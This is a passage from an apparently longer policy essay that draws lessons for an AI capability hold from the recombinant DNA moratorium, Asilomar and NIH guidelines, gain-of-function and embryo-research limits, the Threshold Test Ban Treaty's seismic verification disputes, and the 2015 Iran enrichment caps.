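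Berg changed his mind because he could not be certain his staff were safe. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he also knew that many people entering the field were biochemists who treated viruses much like chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

By the summer of 1973 Cohen and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had put a plasmid with a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the gene worked. Scientists who heard about such results at a conference that June voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that researchers might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects, and that some of the new molecules could endanger laboratory workers and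 the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem.

### The Berg letter

The academy asked Berg to lead the committee. On 26 July 1974 its eleven members published a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new combinations of resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where these did not already occur in nature
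- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself

The letter was much narrower than a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, though people often describe it as one. The committee asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, and it left many experiments out of its request.

The signatories also said how the halt might end. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also proposed an international meeting for early the next year. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen because of the halt.

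### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. A few lawyers also attended, as did 16 journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The legal scholar Alexander Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead on safety, less sympathetic outsiders would step in.

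The participants at the Asilomar conference decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria that survive poorly outside it, and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the new DNA) that cannot easily spread.

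| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Biological containment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement | Joining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes |
| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing vectors until safer ones are available | Copying purified, harmless DNA with a known function |
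| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure than outside | Hosts and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory | Copying random pieces of primate DNA |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and vectors that grow only in the laboratory | Adding drug resistance to a very dangerous human pathogen |

Some experiments remained off limits even with the best containment then available. Researchers were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The scheme partly resembles a capability hold in that scientists could work up to a limit, with stricter precautions as they approached it, and expected to move it as they learned more.

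NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules on the day the Asilomar conference ended. In June 1976, the agency replaced those rules with detailed guidelines, which NIH (1976) described as stricter than the conference's recommendations. The guidelines graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. For EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

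NIH combined weakened strains with physical barriers. The strains greatly reduced the danger from a small accident, but a large culture still needed good barriers. A dense culture of *E. coli* has roughly a billion cells per millilitre, so ten litres contain about ten trillion. If someone spilled all ten litres, a survival rate of one in 100 million would still leave about 100,000 living bacteria.

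### How the rules loosened

Evidence soon suggested that the original fears had been too great. Scientists showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and tests of weakened strains went well. Meanwhile, researchers were copying medically important genes, including the one for insulin, which made the benefits easier to see.

By 1978 NIH considered its guidelines unnecessarily restrictive, and that December it reissued them with a procedure for making changes. The government had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before a meeting, the advisory committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director decided. The agency also added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology.

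*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH later relaxed its rules. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies. In July 1981 it exempted work with that strain from the guidelines. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, had by then proposed making the guidelines voluntary for nearly everyone. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and the new version took effect in April 1982.

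The rules went from strict to exempting most of the research in about five years. The procedure worked well because the main uncertainty concerned a hazard that scientists could test, and the results were reassuring. Almost everyone in the field wanted looser rules, so they were willing to accept those results. The procedure is a weaker guide to what a committee would do if the evidence stayed ambiguous or pointed towards greater danger.

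### Why scientists waited

The National Library of Medicine says that scientists universally observed the 1974 halt. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, says more cautiously that no violations are known. His wording fits the evidence better because nobody was systematically looking for violations. Even so, the halt covered a competitive field in several countries, and no participant has reported breaking it in the decades since.

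Several things made it easy for laboratories to comply with the halt. Few could do the experiments, and the scientists who called for the halt led some of the best laboratories. Cohen and Boyer, who pioneered the technique, both signed the letter and so were holding back too. Some researchers feared infecting themselves or their staff. Complying also delayed only part of a laboratory's work, by a few months, and the laboratory could expect its competitors to resume at about the same time.

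An approaching meeting made the halt easy enough for the biologists to keep, which runs against a standard result about repeated games. A known end date usually weakens cooperation, because near the end nobody has much future cooperation left to lose. Cook-Deegan compares the halt to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, and doubts that they would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines.

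Academic scientists also could not easily benefit from a secret breach, because they gain credit by publishing, and a published experiment shows other experts what the author did. In 1976 the NIH director strengthened this check by asking journal editors to have authors describe their containment. The NIH, which funded the great majority of the work, could also withhold grants.

Once the guidelines were in place, the threat of legislation gave scientists another reason to follow them. Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills on recombinant DNA within a few years. None became law, but some would have stopped the research or required licences. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, could tell scientists who disliked his rules that Congress might impose worse ones. Researchers understood that a scandal would make such bills more likely to pass, so each laboratory had some interest in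 the others' good behaviour.

The recombinant DNA moratorium was poorly verified, but the temptation to cheat was small. AI developers would be much more tempted to cheat on a capability hold. A company can earn money from a more capable model without publishing how it made it, and complying with the hold might mean forgoing that income for years.

### The insulin gene at UCSF

The best-documented breach came in early 1977, under the NIH guidelines. Several groups were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, which would become the first cloned mammalian gene. Researchers at UCSF wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, that made the work easier. NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved it in January, but the rules required the NIH director to certify it before use. News of the approval reached San Francisco by telephone from Miami, and Axel Ullrich, who had been in the country for only six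 months, apparently took it as permission to start. Peter Seeburg, in the same department, used the plasmid for another gene.

Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified pBR322. An NIH official confirmed this to one of the laboratory's directors on 1 March, just as Ullrich was verifying that he had the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with an older plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April. UCSF announced the result on 23 May, only 35 days after that certification, and its scientists did not mention the first attempt.

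A reporter for *Science* revealed the breach on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the California group had finished so quickly under the rules when a rival group at Harvard was taking much longer. Competitors can monitor each other well because they know how long the work should take.

The delay in discovering the breach also makes the clean record of 1974 less convincing. Seven months passed between the NIH official's confirmation and the article in *Science*, about as long as the voluntary halt itself. A similar breach during the halt could easily have stayed secret until the halt ended.

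The episode did no harm. Tests later showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid Ullrich used for the lawful repeat, and NIH certified it in July. The rules used certification as a proxy for safety, and in this case they temporarily barred the safer plasmid. The people involved still had a strong incentive to keep quiet because Congress was debating how far it could trust scientists. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed stricter legislation if the news had come out that spring. In a later patent dispute, a federal judge questioned how complete the university's and NIH's own investigations were.

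Cook-Deegan counts one other violation, a deliberate one. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university was still reviewing his proposal. He had told his collaborators and the patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. He lost his department chairmanship and several grants. These losses hurt him because his career depended on universities, public money and the respect of colleagues.

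### Cambridge writes its own rules

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, a local newspaper ran a cover story about biohazards, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, called public hearings. In the recording used in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room could not follow their abbreviations.

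The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. *Current Opinion*, published at the time by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that took part in the controversy, reported that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended it for another three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. It agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

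The Cambridge city council adopted most of the board's advice 9 to 0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned any experiment for which NIH required stricter containment than P3 with EK2. It set a fine of $200 a day and allowed the city to close an offending laboratory. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, a city committee still had to review and approve it. Cambridge could therefore keep the 1976 limits after NIH relaxed them.

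### Companies outside the guidelines

The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money. A 1980 Senate bill that would only have required such companies to report their work to the government failed. Most companies chose to follow the guidelines anyway. Irving Johnson, of the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that his organisation had also stopped work until after Asilomar.

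Commercial interest was already growing during the halt. Stanford filed a patent application on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, less than four months after both men had signed the Berg letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The halt came while the field was still mainly academic, just before large sums of money entered it. Historians cannot tell from this case whether companies with products to sell would have waited as willingly as academic scientists did.

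Cambridge's ordinance applied to companies, and in 1981 the council extended its rules to large-scale commercial work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that companies came to see local regulation as an advantage because it gave investors some assurance that a frightened town would not suddenly shut a laboratory. In 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology firm, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a Cambridge sink while the company was negotiating to build a much larger plant. Biogen's president had to sample the sewers and answer to city officials. Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and by 2024 ninety of its communities had adopted their own rules.

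Voluntary compliance was probably easier for these companies than it would be for AI developers today. The guidelines covered how companies should contain their organisms, and most of the companies' products did not depend on forbidden experiments. A capability hold would restrict the product itself, and AI companies' existing voluntary commitments let them keep improving it.

### The Soviet weapons programme

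Around the time of the Berg letter, the Soviet Union secretly began applying the new biology to weapons. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the convention had no inspection system. The programme, much of it run through Biopreparat, grew to employ tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

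Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of their friendly delegation were involved in the Soviet weapons programme. Participants did not discuss biological weapons, apparently because they thought the new convention had dealt with them. In June 1982, NIH's advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the convention already prohibited this. The Soviet Union was violating the convention on a huge scale at the time.

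The Asilomar rules relied on people who wanted to publish, needed public grants and feared accidents. Soviet weapons scientists worked in secret for a government that wanted dangerous organisms. No agreement among researchers could have stopped them, and Western scientists could not find out whether they observed even the 1974 halt. A capability hold that relied on researchers' consciences would have the same weakness if a government wanted to break it.

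Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, praise both Asilomar and the convention, noting that no biological attack by one state on another has been documented in fifty years. They do not mention the Soviet programme. Their evidence concerns only the use of biological weapons, but the convention also prohibits making them. Fear of retaliation or of infecting their own populations could also explain why states have refrained from using them.

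### Who should have been in the room

Critics of Asilomar think the scientists kept control by choosing a narrow question. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calls the meeting "inherently political" and argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses to win support for voluntary controls. The audience also heard nothing about Stanford's patent application. According to Cobb, Berg learned of it a few weeks before the meeting and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if others had known, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

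In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation mainly damaged public trust. It may have quietened people and protected scientists' independence for a while, but he argues that it eventually produced distrust. Some scientists instead criticized the halt as an overreaction. James Watson, another signatory of the Berg letter, later called the halt "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine.

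Imperiale and Casadevall concede that people have long questioned whether the right groups attended. They say the process still led to cautious rules, which NIH adjusted as it learned more, and then to human insulin, vaccines and many other useful products. Cook-Deegan adds that inflexible legislation in the 1970s would have been a serious mistake because the hazards proved so small.

The products show that the rules did not stop the research, but not that scientists alone should have written them. In Cambridge, a board of ordinary residents studied the question for months and reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH. The scientists' fear that outsiders would shut down their work was reasonable in 1975 but turned out to be exaggerated, at least there.

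The broader discussion that critics proposed makes agreement harder, as became clear when about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities, and the topics ranged from biological weapons to conservation. Cobb, who attended, reports that the participants could not agree on even one position for each theme. They published 27 separate statements, each needing support from only 10% of those present. The 1975 meeting reached a decision because scientists from one field were considering how to do one kind of experiment safely. Anyone negotiating a hold on AI capability would face a similar choice between a narrow question that a few experts can settle and a broader discussion that more people would consider fair.

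### The pause on gain-of-function research

Virologists, like the biologists before them, voluntarily paused research in 2012. Two labs had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that such a virus might escape and start a pandemic. Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt in January and kept it for about a year.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later let 10 of them continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of proposed experiments.

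The rule depended on a forecast of what an experiment would produce. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover planned work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because it did not expect the altered viruses to become more dangerous to people. Critics still dispute that decision. A capability hold would require similar forecasts, because a regulator would have to judge, before a training run, whether the resulting model would exceed the limit.

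The pause also reached only federally funded research. Cook-Deegan describes how, when the United States refused for years to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, the work moved to private clinics and the government lost its ability to control or even observe it. NIH had great influence over biologists in the 1970s because they had few sources of money other than its grants. Frontier AI companies rely on private investment, so funding restrictions would have much less effect on them.

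### The 14-day limit on human embryos

The 14-day limit on embryo research lasted far longer than the recombinant DNA moratorium. In 1979 an American government ethics board proposed that researchers should not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, Britain made it law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. At about that age a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. People disagree about whether this changes an embryo's moral status, but a limit set in days is easy to check.

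For decades the 14-day limit on growing embryos barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. Then in 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew them for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments to stay within the limit. Some scientists soon called for a longer limit. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growth beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. It said review committees could consider such proposals where the public supported them and national law allowed them. Going past 14 days remained a crime in Britain.

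The limit stood for 37 years before anyone came close to it, and the field's main international body loosened it five years later. Its long survival is therefore weak evidence that a limit can restrain people who are able to cross it, just as the ABM Treaty's survival is weaker evidence if missile defences did not work. However, the researchers who came close in 2016 did stop, and their colleagues changed the guidelines openly instead of ignoring them. A hold on AI capability would begin in conditions like those of 2016, with developers close to the limit and many of them eager to go further.

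Scientists can now also study later development by growing stem cells into structures that closely resemble early embryos, without using an egg or sperm. These structures have no date of fertilisation, so there is no starting point for counting fourteen days.

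## Numerical ceilings on nuclear tests and uranium enrichment

Like the 14-day rule for embryos, two nuclear agreements set a numerical limit and allowed work below it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the size of American and Soviet nuclear tests, and the two governments spent years disputing whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped the level to which the country could enrich uranium. Inspectors could measure enrichment precisely, but uranium at the permitted level was much closer to bomb material than one would guess from the percentage.

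### A limit of 150 kilotons

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations had to draft the text and leave a blank for the yield limit, which the two leaders would settle when they met.

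The two governments settled the limit quickly. The director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because Schlesinger, the defence secretary, would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could monitor all three levels, so van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, conclude that the Americans probably chose 150 because it would disturb their weapons programme least. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could set off explosions of up to about 3,000 kilotons on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

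The limit did not apply until the spring of 1976, and until then both sides could still test devices that exceeded it. The United States tested devices with yields roughly two to seven times the limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later testified that these tests had provided enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles and a new bomb. A capability hold with a start date announced far in advance would encourage a similar rush.

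A companion treaty in 1976 set the same limit for single civil explosions, such as those for digging canals, so that neither side could pass off a weapons test as engineering. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

Neither country ratified the treaties for well over a decade. President Jimmy Carter withdrew them from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing, and the Reagan administration opposed any further limits. But each government had announced in 1976 that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

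### How rock made lawful tests look illegal

Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. An underground explosion sends out pressure waves, and seismologists convert their size into a magnitude, *m*, on a logarithmic scale. They then find the yield, *Y*, in kilotons, from

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*Y*)

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. The United States had such data for its own tests in Nevada and for some French tests in the Sahara, but not for Soviet tests.

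This mattered because the rock under the US and Soviet test sites differs. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries it well. The same bomb therefore produces a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher in Kazakhstan, and applying the Nevada formula there overestimates the yield.

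The overestimate is large because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. Adding Δ to the magnitude multiplies the inferred yield by 10^(Δ/*b*). If Δ is 0.35 and *b* is 0.75, the factor is 10^0.467, or 2.9, and a lawful 150-kiloton test looks like a test of about 440 kilotons.

The American government kept its own constants secret, but the published ones give a similar answer. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives the magnitude as 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(*Y*) for Semipalatinsk and 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(*Y*) for Nevada. A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 6.08, which the Nevada formula converts to about 470 kilotons. The formulas differ by 0.40 units at 150 kilotons and by more for smaller tests, so 0.35 is a reasonable value near the treaty limit but not a constant for every test.

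American scientists had seen the problem before anyone drafted the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also carries seismic waves well, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

### The charge of Soviet cheating

Once the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests far above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that it needed to correct its estimates for the rock. But they recommended only about half the correction the data supported, because they wanted to be sure never to underestimate a Soviet test. With the figures above, a 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at about 260 kilotons after half the correction. From 1981 to 1990 the American government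 repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Supporters of the charge thought the correction was political. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter administration adopted it to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and it lowered the estimated yields of tests that had looked like 300 kilotons. But a test of about 100 kilotons at Semipalatinsk should have produced an uncorrected reading of 300 kilotons.

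The accusers could also point to a marked increase in the size of the largest explosions at the Kazakh site around 1978, which would suggest cheating if the earlier ones had already been at the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment offers another explanation, that the Soviet Union had moved its largest tests there from Novaya Zemlya. It also reports yields for the six largest tests at the site between 1976 and 1986. Calculated from pressure waves alone with a correction of 0.35, they range from 140 to 176 kilotons and average 153, about what one would expect from a country testing right up to the limit.

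These two accounts are not independent, because van der Vink directed the congressional study and Paine worked for an environmental group that ran its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. Stronger support comes from statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, which also found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to defend a limit on testing them.

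### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Much of the argument in Washington concerned a different kind of error, the scatter in individual readings. Officials described American estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. The Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300, twice the limit. That is possible but unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. It is equally likely to measure 600 or more, and a government planning to cheat couldn't know which way the error would go.

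Averaging more measurements also reduces random error. If each has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the average of *n* independent measurements has a factor of *K*^(1/√*n*). Over 25 tests, a factor of two falls to 2^(1/5), or 1.15, so a country that regularly tested at 200 kilotons would stand out from one that stopped at 150. Averaging does not reduce the error from the rock, which makes every test look too large by the same factor, just as steady cheating would. This difference between random and systematic error matters for any measured ceiling, including one on AI capability.

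If the Americans had known the true yield of even a few Soviet tests, they could have calibrated their formula for that site and removed most of the systematic error. The original treaty provided for an exchange of such data once both sides had ratified. The Senate hesitated to ratify partly because it doubted the measurements, so the data that would have improved them did not arrive until 1988. Some experts doubted that an earlier exchange would have helped much, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

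### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. Engineers use that rate to estimate the explosion's power. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

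American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 and decided to settle the argument by measuring an explosion at each other's test site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists estimated it at 140, the planned yield, using the kind of method that American officials considered unreliable. The chief American negotiator said the test was clearly below the limit, and he may well have been right, since CORRTEX had an uncertainty of about 30%. Van der Vink and Paine conclude more generally that if a country tests right up to a limit, some accurate instruments will give readings slightly above it. A limit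 therefore needs either a tolerance for small excesses or a gap between the legal maximum and the level that triggers an accusation.

The White House nevertheless said, in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), that the two experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation", and in June new protocols gave each side the right to use on-site measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaties in September, and they entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the Americans never used the new rights on a Soviet explosion.

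Better measurement only partly explains why the dispute ended. The Office of Technology Assessment had found that seismic methods would be as accurate as CORRTEX once the test site was calibrated, and relations between the two countries were improving rapidly. Van der Vink and Paine think that American officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. They quote a Pentagon official who wrote, soon after leaving the government in 1988, that some of his colleagues valued CORRTEX because discussing it used up time. This is good evidence of some officials' motives, though others may simply have distrusted the Soviet Union. The agencies that judged whether a limit could be verified also wanted to keep testing, and doubts about measurement gave them a respectable reason to resist a stricter limit.

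The 150-kiloton ceiling could survive all this because small breaches mattered little, since 150 kilotons was not a technical threshold. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they expected to notice sustained testing above the limit and thought a single missed test would bring little advantage. Compliance also required little restraint. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 tests and the Soviet Union about 278, while more accurate missiles made very large warheads less important.

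### The limits on Iran

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while bomb designers prefer about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both by spinning uranium gas to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one.

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return, those governments and the United Nations lifted many of their economic sanctions.

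| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched stockpile | 300 kg of uranium gas, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | Continuous access for inspectors | 20 years |
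| Monitoring of uranium mills | Continuous access for inspectors | 25 years |

Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly half running, and several tonnes of enriched uranium. It shipped most of the uranium to Russia and put the surplus centrifuges in storage under seal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could follow uranium from the mine to the centrifuge and ask to visit undeclared sites. A secret enrichment programme would have needed hidden sources of both uranium and centrifuges.

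American officials summarised the result in terms of breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By their account, the agreement lengthened it from two or three months to about a year. This measure excludes the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. Some researchers now want to adapt it to AI.

### Why 3.67% is most of the way to 90%

On a percentage scale, 3.67 looks far from 90. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and on that scale the two are much closer. They begin with a function that gives the value of uranium at a concentration *x*:

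*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

The work to make one kilogram of product is then

*V*(product) + *W* × *V*(waste) − *F* × *V*(feed)

where *F* is the number of kilograms of uranium fed in and *W* the number left as waste. Suppose the plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves waste at 0.3%. One kilogram at 90% requires (90 − 0.3)/(0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kilograms of feed, and leaves 217 of waste. The function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work comes to about 193 units.

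Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67% takes only 4.66 separative work units, but a plant needs about 30 kilograms of it to make one kilogram at 90%. Producing those 30 kilograms takes about 140 units, or 73% of the total work needed to make the kilogram at 90%.

| Level reached | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Units already spent | Units still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 192.9 |
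| 3.67% | 30.2 kg | 140.5 | 52.4 |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177.4 | 15.6 |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188.8 | 4.1 |

The share of the work done by 3.67% depends on what happens to the leftover uranium. The table's figures are for a plant whose later stages leave uranium at natural concentration, which goes back to the start. If those stages instead extract more, leaving uranium at 0.3%, the plant needs less uranium at 3.67%, and reaching that level takes about 124 of the 193 units. In both cases, well over half the work is done by 3.67%.

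Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, so the plant has already removed 114 of the 140. Getting to 90% means removing almost all of the remaining 26, which takes much less work.

The parties could hardly have set the ceiling much lower, since Iran insisted on enriching uranium for power reactors, whose fuel needs roughly this level of enrichment. But even when a ceiling is numerically far below the forbidden level, getting from one to the other may take relatively little work. Anyone choosing a level for a capability hold would have to estimate how much effort separates it from the forbidden level, because a gap in benchmark scores would not show this.

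### Why the stockpile cap mattered

A ceiling on the enrichment level alone would have let Iran accumulate unlimited uranium enriched to 3.67%, and nearly three quarters of the enrichment work for many bombs would already have been done. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, which is the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,360 units of enrichment work, while making it from about 840 kilograms of 3.67% uranium takes only 1,460.

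The 2015 cap allowed 203 kilograms, less than a quarter of that amount. Iran would have had to make up the rest from natural uranium, which raises the remaining work to about 4,400 units. If each centrifuge performs 0.9 units a year, a reasonable figure for the oldest type, the two caps had these effects on breakout time:

| | Ample stock at 3.67% | Stock capped at 203 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centrifuges | 1.9 months | 5.9 months |
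| 5,060 centrifuges | 3.8 months | 11.6 months |

The calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and any others that Iran might bring out of storage. It still comes close to the official estimates of breakout time, which were two to three months before the agreement and a year after it. Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the breakout time, and the stockpile cap triples it. The enrichment ceiling produces a long breakout time only when combined with the limits on centrifuges and the stockpile.

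### How the agreement came apart

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that the agreement did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups, and that its main restrictions would expire. The last objection had some merit, since President Barack Obama, who had negotiated the agreement, acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero after about 13 years, once Iran could use better centrifuges.

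Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then broke them in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded both the stockpile cap and the 3.67% ceiling. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021, restricted inspections in February and enriched to 60% in April. American efforts to revive the agreement failed when Iran rejected a draft in 2022, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. By late 2024 Iran could have made enough material for a bomb in two weeks or less, though it would probably have needed several months to more than a year to build a warhead and fit it to a missile.

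Breakout time measures how quickly a country could produce enough uranium for a bomb if it rushed. Iran instead expanded its enrichment openly over several years, and for most of that time inspectors could report each step. Its rivals had far more warning than the year the agreement was meant to give them, but they could not agree on a response. A long breakout time is of limited use against a country that takes small steps, none of which seems to justify a war.

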